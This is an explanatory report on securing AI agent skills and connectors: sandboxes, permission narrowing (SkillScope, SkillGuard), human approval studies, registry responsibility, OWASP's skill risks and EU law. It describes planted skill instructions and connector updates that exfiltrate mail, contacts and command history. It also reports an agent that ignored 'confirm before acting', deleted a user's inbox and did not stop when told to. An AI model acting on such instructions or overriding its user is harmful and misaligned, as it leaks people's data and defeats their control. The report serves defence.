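Some sandboxes also cover less than their users might expect. Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Claude Code's file tools and any local MCP servers run outside it, on the user's computer, so the sandbox would not restrict a malicious mail connector that runs as a local server. To sandbox these too, the user has to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer).

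Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents and found large differences. OpenClaw and a smaller agent called Nanobot had no network filtering. IronClaw, an agent designed for security, restricted its sandboxed tools to approved addresses, but its sandbox didn't cover tools from MCP servers. NVIDIA's NemoClaw put the whole agent in a sandbox and filtered its network traffic. None of the four separated text from different tools, so a malicious tool's output could still influence how the agent used a legitimate one.

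Sandboxes can make an agent more convenient, because the host program doesn't need to ask the user to approve actions that can't do much harm. In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 percent. But Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since someone has to configure each new capability. For example, a skill that compares train fares fails until the user approves each railway's website, and a user who tires of this may allow access to the whole internet.

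Shared tools could reduce that work for developers. In October 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba gave OpenSandbox, its open-source software for creating and controlling sandboxes, to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026). The foundation also maintains the Agent Skills standard.

### Separate accounts and short-lived tokens

A sandbox on the tenant's computer doesn't protect the mail on her provider's servers. She could open a second mailbox for the agent and have her main one forward receipts to it. A malicious skill would then find receipts but no medical letters or password-reset links. If it made the agent send spam, the messages would come from the agent's address, so her contacts would be less likely to trust them.

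The skill could still steal every receipt in the second mailbox. The tenant would also have to maintain the forwarding rule, the agent would miss any receipt the rule failed to forward, and her landlord would get mail from an unfamiliar address. Separate accounts work better in a company, where an administrator can give an agent its own login to the accounting system with permission to submit claims but not approve them.

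Short-lived access tokens limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. If a token expires after an hour, someone who finds it in a log file the next day can't use it. But an hour is long enough to copy a mailbox. Short expiry times also do little against a malicious skill that is still running, because the host program gets a new token whenever the old one expires.

Host programs usually keep a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that they exchange for new access tokens without asking the user to sign in again. Anyone who steals the refresh token can keep getting access until someone cancels it. Without a refresh token, the user has to sign in repeatedly, and a task that runs overnight may stop halfway through.

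### Actions that exceed the task

These limits usually stay the same whatever the user asks for. Suppose an employee's agent can read her contacts to arrange meetings and can send data to her company's servers. An expense skill could have the agent upload her whole address book while filing a claim for a train ticket. The upload would use only legitimate permissions, even though it has nothing to do with her request.

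In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this task-conditioned over-privilege. They found a real case in deep-work, a skill that tracks a user's working sessions. If the user asks for a graph of the past week, the skill also instructs the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram, then to collect and send out network settings and the user's command history.

Their definition considers one action $a$ at a time, such as reading a file or sending a message. It covers only sensitive kinds of action, including access to private data, sending data out, running commands and making lasting changes. If $\sigma$ is the skill and $p$ is the user's request, the action is excessive when:

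$$\neg\,\text{Auth}_p(a)\ \lor\ \text{Unnec}_\sigma(a,p)$$

An action is excessive if the request didn't authorise it or the task doesn't need it. Authorisation depends on what the action does, where its data comes from, where the data goes and what else changes as a result.

To test whether the task needs the action, the researchers remove it and run the skill again. Let $\tau$ be the record of the original run and $\tau'$ the record of the run without $a$. Then:

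$$\text{Unnec}_\sigma(a,p) = \text{CorePres}_p(\tau,\tau') \land \text{GoalSat}_p(\tau,\tau')$$

CorePres is true if the second run keeps the main steps and effects the request called for. GoalSat is true if the second run still achieves the user's goal. The action is unnecessary only if both are true.

Suppose the employee says, "Look through my receipts and file a claim for yesterday's train ticket." The definition gives these results:

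| What the expense skill does | Authorised? | Needed? | Excessive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the train receipt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Opens a hotel receipt from last year | Yes | No | Yes |
| Takes her account number from a bank statement because the claim form requires it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uploads her contacts | No | No | Yes |

The bank statement example shows why the definition includes both conditions. The agent needs the account number to finish the form, but the employee gave it permission to look through receipts, not bank records, so it should ask her for the number.

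If she had instead asked the agent to copy her contacts into the company's directory, the same upload would be authorised and necessary. A scanner that labels the whole skill safe or dangerous can't make this distinction. The definition is also hard to apply because people leave a lot out of their requests. "Sort out my expenses" could reasonably authorise opening a bank statement, and software has to guess whether it does.

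### Three systems for narrowing permissions

SkillScope, the system that Wu and colleagues built on this definition, changes a skill before anyone uses it:

1. It maps the actions in SKILL.md and the scripts, and a language model picks out those that may not fit the skill's stated purpose.
2. It writes sample requests that would lead to each of these actions, then runs the skill with and without the action. A language model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task needed it.
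3. It rewrites the skill so that the agent takes an excessive action only when the user's request calls for it. The new expense skill might tell the agent to upload contacts only if the user asks for that.

The researchers tested SkillScope on 200 real skills they had labelled by hand, half of which contained excessive actions. It identified 95 of those 100 skills and wrongly flagged 6 of the others. They counted an excessive action once for each request that triggered it. Rewriting the 95 skills reduced the count by 88.6 percent, from 472 to 54. Including the 35 cases that SkillScope missed lowers the reduction to about 82 percent.

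With the rewritten skills, the agent completed all 249 legitimate tasks in the test. When the researchers deleted the excessive actions instead, it completed only 144, because some tasks needed those actions. However, the test requests appear to be the same ones SkillScope generated to write its conditions, so SkillScope might do worse on new requests.

Many of the new conditions are only sentences in SKILL.md, and the agent still took some excessive actions because it overlooked a condition among the skill's other instructions. The analysis can also miss behaviour that doesn't appear in the skill's files or during the test runs.

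Wu and colleagues also ran SkillScope on 68,312 skills from public registries and found excessive actions in 6,590, or 9.6 percent. That is at least thirty times the share of malicious skills found in the large studies with manual review. Most of these skills were therefore probably written carelessly rather than maliciously, and deleting them all from the registries would remove many useful ones.

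*SkillGuard* enforces a skill's declared permissions in software by checking tool calls while the agent runs. It reads the permissions from each skill's manifest and examines scripts to determine which permissions they would use. In one example, a skill for editing Word documents contained a planted instruction to run a backup script that sent the document to an attacker. SkillGuard blocked the script because the manifest didn't include permission to send data to the web.

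The researchers tested SkillGuard with three agents and 50 skills, each in two versions with planted attacks. Successful attacks fell from 108 to 58 in 300 runs. In the 124 runs where the researchers could judge the legitimate task, the number completed fell from 108 to 100, and all eight lost tasks were on OpenAI's Codex. SkillGuard increased token use by 24.7 percent on average. It nearly doubled Codex's running time but shortened Claude Code's by 43 percent, because Claude Code tended to stop when SkillGuard blocked an action.

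The researchers approved every request for a permission listed in a skill's manifest, so attentive users might stop more attacks. But the researchers also wrote the manifests, from clean copies of the skills. A malicious publisher would write its own manifest and could include whatever permissions the attack needed.

Even an accurate manifest can be too broad. SkillGuard couldn't stop a planted instruction to forward every message in an inbox, because the email skill needed permission to send mail for its ordinary work. Similarly, an expense skill allowed to send claims over the network might also be able to upload contacts. The researchers suggest listing the specific addresses a skill can contact, which would stop an upload to a stranger's server but not one to the company's own server.

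*From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trains agents to grant less access when they divide a task among other agents, called subagents, and decide which files and tools each one receives. A skill often describes what each step of a task requires, so the researchers used skills to generate examples of suitable permissions. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model on 2,871 examples that had passed an automated check.

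On a test of managing subagents, the model granted tool permissions more precisely after training. Precision, roughly the share of granted permissions that the subtasks needed, rose from 59.9 to 73.3 percent for tools and from 35.4 to 59.5 percent for files. The model also completed more of the tasks. In one case, a subagent had to read a legal definition in a single document. The original model gave it a whole folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it only that document and a reading tool.

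An agent trained this way might give a subagent the train receipt and the claim form but not the employee's contacts, so an expense skill would have no contacts to upload. But the researchers didn't test this against attacks, and a malicious skill might get the main agent to grant more access. Even after training, about 40 percent of the file access the model granted was unnecessary by the test's measure.

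| | SkillScope | SkillGuard | *From Procedures to Permissions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it limits access | Rewrites the skill before use | Checks tool calls against a manifest | Trains the agent to give subagents less access |
| Test set | 200 real skills | 50 skills with planted attacks, on three agents | A benchmark for managing subagents |
| Harmful actions stopped | 88.6% of the excessive actions it had detected | 46% fewer successful attacks | Not tested |
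| Legitimate tasks broken | None of 249 | 8 fewer completed, out of 124 | No overall loss; completion rose from 45.0% to 56.6% |
| Overhead | About 46,700 tokens per skill, once per version | 24.7% more tokens per run | Training; no figure for added cost in use |

The results don't show which system is safest, because SkillScope's test counted excessive actions in real skills, while SkillGuard's counted planted attacks that succeeded. The two systems could work together, with a registry rewriting a skill when its publisher submits it and the host program still checking each call.

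### Asking the user first

Asking the user for confirmation is most useful before an irreversible action, such as a payment or a public post. The user knows whether she meant to pay a particular person, so she can prevent harm that software may not recognise.

The host program has to enforce the pause for confirmation, because an agent can ignore an instruction to ask first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming, and didn't stop when she told it to.

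Yan tested how well people without software jobs supervise an agent. The participants followed it through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. One group of 34 had to approve or deny each of 18 actions, described in plain language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet. The group blocked 59.6 percent of these seven and approved 94.1 percent of the actions the tasks required.

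Human approval therefore stopped more than half of the overreach, with little loss of useful work. But about a third of the group approved the permanent deletion. The participants also had nothing real to lose, and they saw only 18 prompts, spending about eight seconds on each. At that rate, 100 prompts would take 13 minutes, and the agent couldn't work while its user slept.

People did far worse in a larger test with longer sessions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers using the coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the prompt came early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

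The two studies differ in ways that could explain much of the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, so her participants had good reason to keep looking for it. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to everyday use. They also saw technical commands, which are harder to judge than a sentence about deleting a timesheet. But they weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

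Anthropic's data from ordinary use also suggests that users' answers depend on the type of question. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Most of the prompts probably deserve approval, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off altogether.

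Software practitioners describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Respondents may overstate their care, so the true share who read requests carefully could be lower.

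About three quarters of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 58.9 percent said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Nearly all were more comfortable with read-only access, but an agent with read-only access can still leak what it reads.

Reading an approval prompt carefully doesn't help if the prompt leaves out what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, some of which may be among those 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a Python setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. The study covers only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often approval prevented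 damage.

In Yan's study, another group of 35 people set permanent rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 but blocked only about 40 percent of the overreach. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were then asked about. Yan assigned some later recruits directly to this group, so the comparison isn't fully random.

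Another alternative is automated review, which Anthropic began making the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. In this "auto mode", software checks each action and blocks those it considers risky. Auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the 1,053 testers had seen. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so blocking those too would have raised the share to just 89.6 percent.

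Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, didn't report how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in that test, so it's unclear how much the blocking would reduce usefulness. In a separate test, the check missed 7 percent of attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research, even after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

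A host program can make that review easier by asking for approval less often and describing what each action would do. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action, and not treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference. The employee can't judge much from an expense skill prompt like "Run submit.py", but if the prompt is "Upload 412 contacts to an outside server", she can see at once that the action has nothing to do with her train ticket.

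## Who is responsible for what a registry distributes

Someone has to screen add-ons, limit what they can do and clean up after an attack. The publisher of a malicious connector is to blame for the harm, but may be anonymous and is unlikely to help repair it. The others who could help have different information and different powers:

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | The code and, for a hosted connector, the data passing through it | The add-on itself |
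| Registry operator | Submitted files or entries, the publisher's account, users' reports | Whether new users can find and install the add-on |
| Maker of the host program | How its program handles tool descriptions and calls | Warnings, approval prompts, which connectors the program accepts |
| Standards body | Weaknesses in the format that people bring to its attention | What publishers can declare and host programs can check |
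| Online service, such as a mail provider | Each request that arrives with a user's token or key | Whether to accept the request or cancel the credential |
| Employer | Which add-ons its staff use, if it keeps a list | Which add-ons and accounts it allows |
| User | What she asked for and what she got | Whether to install the add-on, remove it or cancel its access |

### An email connector that turns malicious

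The connector postmark-mcp sent mail correctly for fifteen versions before an update began copying every message to its developer. If a shop had been using it to send invoices, the updated version would have sent the developer a copy of each one.

The package catalogue npm received the new version before any user did. It could have compared the code with the previous version and held the update for review, since an unexplained address in a mail connector is suspicious even if it is only one line. The MCP Registry couldn't have done this because it doesn't store code.

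The shop's host program had little chance of noticing, because an approval prompt would have shown only the customer's address.

Postmark, which delivered the mail, was better placed to notice that one address was receiving copies from many unrelated businesses. But it would have had to look for patterns across its customers' mail, and some businesses deliberately blind-copy an archive or a sales system. If the developer had hosted the connector, he could have saved the messages on his own server without adding a recipient, and Postmark would have received nothing unusual.

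After Koi exposed the connector, the shop had to remove its copy, replace its Postmark key and tell its customers that a stranger had their invoices. Those customers had not chosen the agent, the connector or the registry, and they could not have prevented the leak.

The developer deserves the blame, but npm and the makers of host programs were best placed to protect users, because one decision by either can protect thousands of people. A shop owner would have had to read the code of every update to protect their own business.

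An employer can at least prepare by approving connectors centrally. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, according to Anthropic, an Owner adds a connector for the whole organisation before members connect their own accounts. The employer then has a list of approved connectors and can work out more quickly whose credentials to replace, though the list won't include anything employees install in other agents.

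Checking every change would produce many alarms about ordinary development. From mid-May to the end of June 2026, PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors already live in Claude and ChatGPT. Of these, 931 (37 percent) changed. Their developers added 1,686 tools and rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions. Dropbox's connector went from 8 tools to 24. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring for such changes, doesn't report that any of them were malicious.

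A host program could reduce the alarms by asking for new approval only when a connector gains new abilities. In PromptArmor's count, 21 connectors that could previously only read data gained tools to create, edit or delete it, and users would reasonably want a warning about those changes. But this rule wouldn't have helped the shop, because the malicious update used the connector's existing permission to send mail.

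### Open publication and curated stores

An open registry lets a volunteer publish a connector for a service whose owner will never build one, such as a small library's booking system. Some curated stores don't allow this. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* rule out plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to other companies' services. If the library's software supplier isn't interested in building a connector, members can't get one from ChatGPT's directory.

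A company that runs a store can also use the store's rules to protect its own business. OpenAI requires plugins to do something its own products don't already do, and lets them sell only physical goods. Neither rule has much to do with security. The first could exclude a competitor whose version of a feature is better than OpenAI's.

Open registries also make faults easier to find. Koi could examine postmark-mcp because npm made the package public, and researchers could measure malicious skills because they could download whole catalogues. This may make open registries look worse than reviewed stores, where outsiders can't read the server code behind a hosted connector.

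Anyone can curate their own list from an open catalogue. When the Model Context Protocol project launched its registry, it invited marketplaces and companies to build their own lists from the same data. A hospital, for example, could approve ten connectors and block the rest. The developer of a blocked connector would lose the hospital's business but could still reach other users.

The case for a curated store is that most people can't make use of this openness. The shop owner is unlikely to read a connector's code or know what to look for. A store can check the publisher's identity, test the tools with a demonstration account and remove a dangerous connector for everyone. It also has a reputation to lose, and gives users an obvious place to complain.

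Curated stores might well have rejected postmark-mcp. Anthropic's directory policy requires developers to own or control the services their connectors reach, so an outside developer's connector to Postmark would violate it. The connector would probably also violate OpenAI's rule against unofficial connectors. But these rules wouldn't exclude an official connector whose developer later added harmful code or lost control of its account to an attacker.

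Users may also overestimate how much a store checks. According to Anthropic's guide to its labels, the company scans each submission automatically and lists it as "Community" by default. Some connectors receive a "Verified" label after reviewers test that each tool works, but verification "isn't a security audit", and the developer can change the tools afterwards. Community and Verified connectors can have the same access to a user's account.

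The store's legal terms put most of the responsibility on publishers. A June 2026 version requires each publisher to cover any claims against Anthropic that arise from the publisher's software. Anthropic may test listed software at any time but isn't obliged to monitor it. Anthropic says in its directory policy that it conducts ongoing reviews, so it may do more than the terms require. The terms are between Anthropic and publishers, so they don't settle what Anthropic owes a user whose mail is stolen.

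A curated store is the better default for someone connecting a mailbox or a company's files, mainly because it makes impersonation harder. The large studies of malicious skills covered open registries, so it is unclear how much safer a curated store is.

### What the rules allow

OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, the rules for ClawHub as they stood in June 2026, bans deception and abuse but leaves publishers more freedom than either AI company does:

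| | OpenClaw's ClawHub | OpenAI's directory | Anthropic's directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectors to someone else's service | Allowed, without impersonation | Not if the connector is unofficial | Only if the developer owns or controls the service |
| Instructions that the agent fetches from elsewhere | No general ban | No general ban, but no concealed behaviour | Banned |
| Transferring money | Only with clear human approval | Banned | Banned without written permission |
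| Advertising | No general ban | Banned | Banned |
| Support | Users report flaws to the publisher | Publisher must give support contacts | Publisher must give verified contacts |

Some of the skills described earlier would therefore be treated differently in each place. Money-radar, a financial adviser skill that steered users to its publisher's referral links, would break both companies' advertising rules. On ClawHub, the outcome would depend on whether moderators considered it deceptive. The Moltbook skill, which regularly fetched new instructions from a website, would break Anthropic's rule even if the website never did anything harmful.

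ClawHub's rules are more detailed about abuse of the registry itself. They ban fake downloads, accounts opened to evade a ban, and hundreds of near-identical listings with little use. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub checks publishers daily for signs of such abuse and may ban an account automatically if the signs continue after a warning. ClawHub doesn't repair publishers' code.

OpenAI's rules cover tool descriptions in the most detail. A description must match what the tool does and must not influence how the model uses another plugin. The description of Invariant Labs' calculator did this to redirect email. Publishers must also label whether each tool only reads data, whether it can do something destructive or irreversible, and whether it reaches the wider internet. OpenAI classes a tool that sends email irreversibly as potentially destructive. The labels help the host program decide when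 to warn the user, but they don't replace permission checks.

Anthropic's directory is easier to get into than the word "reviewed" may suggest. Anyone with a paid Claude plan can submit a connector, though on Team and Enterprise plans only an Owner can. Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* promises no listing fee, no negotiated contract and no faster review for favoured companies.

The open MCP Registry requires technical proof that developers control their domain names. Anthropic's policy also requires developers to verify that they control their domains, but its directory doesn't require the same technical proof. The registry therefore gives users stronger evidence of who controlled a domain name, even though it does almost no moderation and Anthropic reviews what its directory lists.

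### What the Agentic AI Foundation governs

In October 2026, Anthropic donated Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The donation included the standard's name and logo, its GitHub organisation and the agentskills.io domain. The Agentic AI Foundation hosted three projects in December 2025 and now hosts ten, including MCP, the Agent2Agent protocol and an open-source agent called goose.

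Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the Agent Skills standard as individuals. One of the two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra, works at Anthropic, so the company still has influence over the format. Developers can use the standard or contribute to it without joining the foundation.

Anthropic has proposed that the maintainers begin with versioned releases, a formal process for suggesting changes, and security guidance for people who write and install skills. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement what the guidance would recommend. With versioned releases, a host program's developers could state exactly which rules it follows. The maintainers could then, for example, give `allowed-tools` one meaning everywhere, making it easier to tell whether a program complies.

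Even a much better format wouldn't give the foundation control over most registries. ClawHub and skills.sh can list folders that contain a SKILL.md file without the foundation's permission, and it can't order them to scan a skill or ban a publisher.

The foundation might gain some influence through the name and logo, for instance by allowing only host programs that enforce declared permissions to use the logo. But a program can load a text file without the logo, and an attacker would have no reason to follow the rules.

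The MCP Registry is an exception because the MCP project, which belongs to the foundation, runs it. Its maintainers can set publishing rules and remove entries, and they are responsible for publisher authentication and moderation tools. The six success criteria in the MCP working group's charter include uptime, a stable API and the number of popular connectors listed, but none measures how many malicious entries get through or how quickly the maintainers remove them.

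### OWASP's ten risks

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes widely used lists of software security risks. Its *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026) covers skills from when they are written through everyday use. OWASP issued a draft in June and version 1.0 on August 17. The Top 10 project still has "incubator" status, OWASP's label for early work.

The names in the table are from the August version, as listed in Ankerholz's *Top 10 Agentic Skills Risks from OWASP* (2026). The remedies are from the June draft, except the fifth, which is from Adversa AI's *OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10 explained* (2026).

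| Risk | What can go wrong | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Malicious Skills | A useful-looking skill contains an attack | Signatures and registry scans |
| 2. Supply Chain Compromise | An attacker takes over an account or poisons a component | Records of origin and public logs of changes |
| 3. Over-Privileged Skills | A skill has more access than its job requires | Declarations limited to the necessary permissions |
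| 4. Insecure Metadata | A skill gives a false name or understates its permissions | Automated checks of the declarations |
| 5. Untrusted External Instructions | A skill relies on a web page that someone can change | A stored copy of the page, or a hash check each time |
| 6. Weak Isolation | A skill runs with the agent's full access | Containers and sandboxes |
| 7. Update Drift | Users miss a fix or receive a harmful update | Fixed versions and hash checks |
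| 8. Poor Scanning | An attack hidden in prose passes a code scanner | Checks of meaning and behaviour |
| 9. No Governance | An organisation doesn't know which skills its staff use | An inventory, audits and identity controls |
| 10. Cross-Platform Reuse | A skill loses its restrictions when someone moves it to another agent | A common format and a new check after each move |

In June, the fifth risk was unsafe deserialization, in which a program runs hidden code while loading stored data. Its replacement covers skills like Moltbook's and applies to skills that contain no code.

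OWASP's June draft rated the first two risks critical, the next four high and the last four medium. Ankerholz gives the same ratings for version 1.0, but Adversa AI, which helped review that version, reports that OWASP is withholding severity scores until a new scoring system is ready at the end of 2026. Adversa AI also says the risks are numbered along a skill's path from publication to use, and that the order isn't a ranking.

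In its technical report, Snyk found prompt injection in only 91 percent of the malicious skills it confirmed, but the draft states that Snyk found both malicious code and malicious instructions in all of them.

The draft also divides responsibilities among publishers, platform operators and users. Publishers should sign their skills, ask for few permissions and fix flaws. Platform operators should verify publishers, scan skills, warn users about risky permissions and remove malicious skills quickly. Users should choose trusted publishers, understand the permissions they grant and periodically review their installed skills. This division is reasonable for honest mistakes, but the advice to users would have done little to protect the shop, because its connector had a clean record until the update.

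Adversa AI recommends that organisations start with an inventory, then turn on isolation and narrow each skill's credentials, and leave scanning until later. It reviewed nine public incidents involving coding agents between June 2025 and July 2026 and found that malicious skills caused none of them. Legitimate tools did the damage because they had too much authority or too little containment. The sample is small and covers only coding agents, while campaigns such as ClawHavoc mostly affected general-purpose agents. Adversa AI also offers software that carries out the first steps it recommends. Still, the incidents are a reason to hold employers and the makers of host programs responsible for limiting access, even when a registry has done its job.

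### Legal duties in the European Union

The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software on the EU market. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*. Most of the other duties begin on December 11, 2027, as Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains.

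A manufacturer has 24 hours to send a first report and 72 hours to add more information, and must later file a final report. Fermigier (2026), in *Cyber Resilience Act*, notes that this applies even to products already on the market. A company that sells a mail connector would have to report attackers who were exploiting a flaw in it, but a criminal who published the connector to steal mail is unlikely to comply.

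The act treats much free software differently. According to Sorena's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the act doesn't apply to people who merely contribute code to a free project that isn't their responsibility. A free component meant for other manufacturers' products counts as being on the market only if its original manufacturer makes money from it. Hosting software in an open repository doesn't by itself put that software on the market. These statements are in the act's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but don't create duties on their own.

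On July 27, 2026, the European Commission published guidance on how it interprets the act, including how the act treats free software. Fermigier reads the guidance as sparing individual contributors and projects that make no money. The guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a definitive ruling, according to Thomas Murray's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

Rosa would therefore probably have no duties under the act if she shared send-receipts for free as a hobby. If she sold it, she might be a manufacturer, depending on what the skill contained. The act defines software as computer code, and many skills consist only of instructions in ordinary language. It is unclear whether a court would treat those instructions as software on the grounds that an agent acts on them.

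The act may cover some hosted connectors but not others. Fermigier notes that it doesn't cover web services, but it does cover remote processing that a product needs in order to work and that its manufacturer is responsible for. The act could therefore cover the server behind a paid mail app as part of the app, but it might not cover a connector offered only as an online service.

ClawHub probably doesn't become a manufacturer just by storing other people's free skills. It is less clear whether a company becomes one if it also tests connectors, recommends them and offers them inside a paid product.

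The foundation may have lighter duties under the act's category for open-source stewards, which are organisations that support free software intended for commercial use without being its manufacturer. According to BCLP's *The Cyber Resilience Act's obligations for open source software*, the definition is broad enough to include the Linux Foundation. A steward's duties include documenting a cybersecurity policy. The category could cover the foundation's support for MCP software, but a written standard such as Agent Skills is a less obvious fit.

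The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and expressly includes software. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A manufacturer can't avoid liability just because the defect arrived in a later update that it controlled. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for that product.

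The directive would be little help to the shop. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. A leaked invoice hasn't been destroyed or corrupted, and the directive's recitals distinguish data loss from data leaks. Customers whose details had leaked would more likely rely on data-protection law. The directive could matter more if a faulty skill deleted someone's family photos.

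The Digital Services Act has applied in full since February 17, 2024, and covers services offered to people in the EU wherever the provider is based. A hosting service generally isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. It must give people a way to report illegal content and, in most cases, explain its decision to anyone whose content it removes. The act doesn't impose a general duty to monitor content, and a service doesn't lose its protection merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content.

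ClawHub fits the definition of a hosting service fairly well because it stores files for its publishers. If it is one, scanning skills wouldn't by itself make it liable for every malicious skill it misses, but it could lose its protection from liability if it ignored a well-documented report of a password stealer. skills.sh is harder to classify because it only links to skills stored on GitHub, so the duty to remove the files would more naturally fall on GitHub.
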